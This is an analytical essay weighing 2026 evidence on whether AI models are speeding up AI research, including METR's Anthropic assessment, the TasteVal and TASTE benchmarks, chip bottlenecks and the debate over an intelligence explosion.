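There are exceptions, since a full training run can take months and researchers' sense of which small tricks will still work in a much larger model is usually unwritten. But a laboratory can give models nearly everything on Wang's list, so if they still fall short at AI research, a lack of ability is a more likely explanation than it would be if they fell short in a hospital.

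Researchers come up with ideas, choose experiments to test them, run the experiments and interpret the results. Models are much better at some of these tasks than at others.

### Anthropic at about twice its old pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at a whole laboratory. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

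Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

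METR's 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look bigger than it was.

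METR guesses that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it is much less sure of the 80%. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus.

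In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, someone who writes code 12 times faster would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That is probably the most unfortunate redaction for anyone trying to judge Wang's claim.

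Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI is the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material.

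A doubling is a big effect, and it came sooner than some well-informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. But models can double a laboratory's pace without being intelligent enough to run it. Brinsa reports that METR mainly found AI helping people do research, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of training.

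### Agents that carry out instructions well

Much of that help is with execution. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

AI companies' own figures show how quickly they have handed AI research over to models. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it needs only high-level human supervision. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. According to DeepTech, OpenAI's research division was getting about 3.1 workdays from agents for every human workday by mid-August.

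These numbers measure how much agents work, and a company can spend seven times as much on agents without learning seven times as much. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel interviewed John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Schulman said a model can write far more code than a person without making anyone 100 times more productive, because the work gets stuck wherever the model's judgement is weaker or it can't check itself well enough.

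### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well a model decides which experiment to run next, separately from how well it codes. Schulman's remark concerns this kind of judgement.

They therefore split the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, wrote the program, ran it and reported the result. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gained no advantage from being better at programming. Each Researcher had 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and 120 hours in total to get the best score it could. The eight tasks included selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist malicious prompts.

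Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task with the same Coder and budgets, but without AI help in designing experiments or reading the results. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to match a given score. If the researcher takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

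| Model | Multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The intervals are wide because results differ a lot between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

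The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's final score, has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of recent acceleration. Both trends can hold because progress on a task usually flattens out. If an expert gains very little in the last 20 hours, a model that is slightly better throughout will pass the expert's final score long before the end. It will look twice as efficient even though it finishes only a little ahead.

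All eight tasks give the Researcher a clear score to aim for, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data behind it on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, chance could explain the drop, and the experts never worked under these harder conditions, so they might have done worse too. Opus 5.0 did show some judgement. It often built its own test from public data that resembled its guess at the hidden data, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data and got misleading results.

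Thinking longer also seems to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the interval included no gain. The model began to write down numerical predictions in advance, list reasons for stopping an experiment and search more of the literature. If the gain is real, it is a small point against Wang, because the model reasoned more but had the same tools and budget for experiments.

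### Reading the results

Models did worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Training the same model twice with different random starting numbers gives slightly different scores. The strongest human participants first measured that variation, then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

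A researcher who mistakes luck for progress can spend days building on a result that isn't real. GPT-6 Astra made a related mistake at Epoch AI when it took its own blank results for a discovery. Statistics textbooks teach the remedy, which is to repeat the experiment, so a lack of knowledge doesn't convincingly explain the mistake. But a scaffold could easily enforce the habit by counting only gains that hold up in a second run.

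Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. They compared the models' errors with two levels: the error from always predicting the previous score, and the lowest error possible given random variation between runs. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these levels. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it around October 2030. A laboratory could then skip many experiments whose results a model can predict.

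### Where the ideas come from

There is less evidence that models have good ideas of their own. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 final submissions by originality, from tuning a known recipe, through combining or modifying published methods, to inventing something new. The model found no inventions among them or among roughly 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

The experts invented nothing either. About 20% of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little to make invention worthwhile, and the test doesn't show whether models or experts would be better at it with more time.

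TasteVal also gives every Researcher its problem in advance. Choosing a problem worth solving is a separate skill, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something close to it. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. The test measures agreement with people rather than accuracy about which project would succeed, so a model with unusual but excellent judgement would do badly on it.

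Jerry Tworek helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models as a vice president of research, and now runs Core Automation, a start-up whose goal is to be the world's most automated AI laboratory. In an interview published in Chinese in 许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*, he said that AI agents are very good at following fairly clear instructions but poor at open-ended exploration and at forming precise hypotheses. He said their ideas are often weak, and the more varied ones are usually bad. His company still relies largely on people for insight and direction.

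This is nearly the reverse of Wang's diagnosis that models have the intelligence but lack the practical side. Tworek thinks the practical side is good enough that a month-long experiment might be cut to a day, but that the thinking lags behind. But Tworek also said that no model understands the subject as deeply as someone who has spent ten years on it, and ten years of experience is clearly know-how. Wang could accept all of Tworek's observations and keep his own list, but he would have to stretch "know-how" to cover the ability to have good ideas.

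### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Patel still thinks models learn poorly on the job, but he has become much more bullish about automated AI research. On 13 November he wrote that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as next year.

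He starts with mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem this autumn. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that these systems prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel took this as support for his own argument, since the models solved that problem without those abilities. Mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that only proves conjectures gives them part of what they want, but an AI company just wants a recipe that trains better models and doesn't much mind if nobody has a theory of why it works.

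His example is the transformer architecture. Before Google researchers published it in 2017, others had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to pass information across long texts and to do more of the training in parallel. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. A persistent machine with knowledge of every neighbouring field might make such combinations routinely. TasteVal gives this some support, because its human experts also mostly combined known methods.

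However, hindsight makes the example look easier than it was. In 2015 researchers could have combined published methods in thousands of ways, and somebody had to guess which combination deserved months of work. Making that guess is much closer to what Baig and colleagues tested than to what Jaffe and Sherburn tested. AI research also has no equivalent of Lean, which checks whether a proof is correct, whatever its length. A trick that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out can take a great deal of computing.

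Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees with Patel about the engineering but not about the rest. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together. Speed and cost per answer are easy to measure, so agents can keep improving them. He also thinks it is reasonable to expect pretraining research to be automated within two or three years, at least for choosing data and architectures for the present kind of model.

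But Lambert doesn't think this will make models "dramatically different in nature", and he isn't counting on economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. If he's right, Wang could be right about automated AI research but wrong about superintelligence, because the automated researchers would mostly produce cheaper and faster versions of what already exists. Lambert also thinks good ideas may become much more valuable than good execution, which would mean a shortage of good ideas similar to the one Tworek sees today.

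Tworek is more hopeful about the ideas than his description of them suggests. 许 presents him as predicting that the whole cycle, from hypothesis to tested result, will run without people in two years. In the interview, Tworek made a more cautious forecast, that people would keep an important role for at least two more years. His company's plans depend on automation arriving, so he has a reason to be optimistic. He also thinks the transformer now holds progress back, and wants to replace it with a design that can learn while people use it. If that works, it would address Patel's complaint about learning on the job.

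### When the chips run short

Every experiment needs computing power, and an AI company can copy an automated researcher far more easily than it can buy chips. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for experiments, and a serious test of an idea uses 1,000 of them for three days. The laboratory can run ten tests at a time, or about 100 a month. If it had a hundred times as many automated researchers, it would have a hundred times as many proposals but could still test only about 100 of them a month.

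In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work by both people and AI, and compute is the computing power for testing ideas. In this formula, ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and doubling the pace through labour alone takes about 3.5 times the labour.

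Tadepalli applies this to METR's estimate. A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because otherwise many of their ideas will go untested. If AI doubled the labour and Anthropic doubled the chips to match, progress would double, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46. In that case, Tadepalli estimates that AI is directly responsible for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. METR found that training compute didn't grow unusually fast, but this doesn't settle whether extra chips contributed, because the chips used to test ideas are a separate input from those used to train the finished model.

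A shortage of chips could also determine whether automated research keeps speeding up. The October paper uses a number called the returns to research effort. If it is 1.2, doubling the total research ever done improves the software by 1.2 doublings. The paper's central estimates, based on historical data from three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The table uses Greenblatt's formula to show how long each doubling of software quality would take relative to the one before, assuming each doubling also doubles the amount of AI labour. It covers the paper's range and adds a lower value for comparison.

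| Returns to research | Chips double along with labour | Chips stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 62% longer |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 22% longer |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 2% shorter |

Progress accelerates across the paper's whole range if there are enough chips, but if the supply is fixed, it slows down almost everywhere in that range and barely accelerates at the top. The calculation is crude, but it explains why intelligent people can look at similar evidence and expect either an explosion or a slowdown. In the paper's own scenario, which assumes full automation and no new bottleneck in chips or data, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take around five weeks.

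Intelligence can make up for some of the missing chips. A Researcher with Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 gets as much from one chip as the experts would from a chip 2.3 times as fast. Accurate predictions make some experiments unnecessary, and any discovery that reduces the compute needed for training also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. If judgement about experiments kept doubling every three months, it would improve faster than the supply of chips could plausibly grow. But more intelligence would then still be the best remedy for a shortage of experiments, which is a problem for Wang's argument that intelligence is no longer the bottleneck.

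TasteVal's results may not hold for large training runs, since its tasks fit on a single chip and most take under ten minutes to score. Good judgement cannot shorten a three-month run to an afternoon. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a company running a million of them has fewer chips left for their experiments.

### A loop that might be too weak

Ramez Naam (2026) thinks better AI doesn't speed up AI research nearly enough to cause runaway progress. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September, he estimated that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters keep underestimating AI.

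In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) sums up Naam's reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability adds less speed than the last, faster progress needs exponentially more money and chips, and nobody could yet see an acceleration. METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic, so the last reason now looks weak. That finding doesn't refute the other three, because a laboratory can go twice as fast for a year and then run into diminishing returns.

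Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues that addresses a similar question. In that model, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index raises research effort by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9%, which is below the threshold but much closer to it than Naam's figure. Their estimate left out the benefit of better-chosen experiments. With that benefit included, the loop passes the threshold for most of their range of assumptions, provided that AI directs all the experiments and the laboratory spends nothing on human researchers. If people still receive a third of the research budget, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and under none once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

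The remaining human work therefore matters a lot. A laboratory where AI does 90% of the research may be very fast but still depend on the few people who decide what is worth trying. Tests so far suggest that models are weakest at making that decision.

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that people should be arguing about the loop. In his introduction to the essay, he called himself agnostic about a runaway process, since ordinary progress is already making AI superhuman in one respect after another. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. On that view, Wang could conclude that machines will surpass people even without automated AI research, but his claim that superintelligence is arriving now requires it or something equally powerful.
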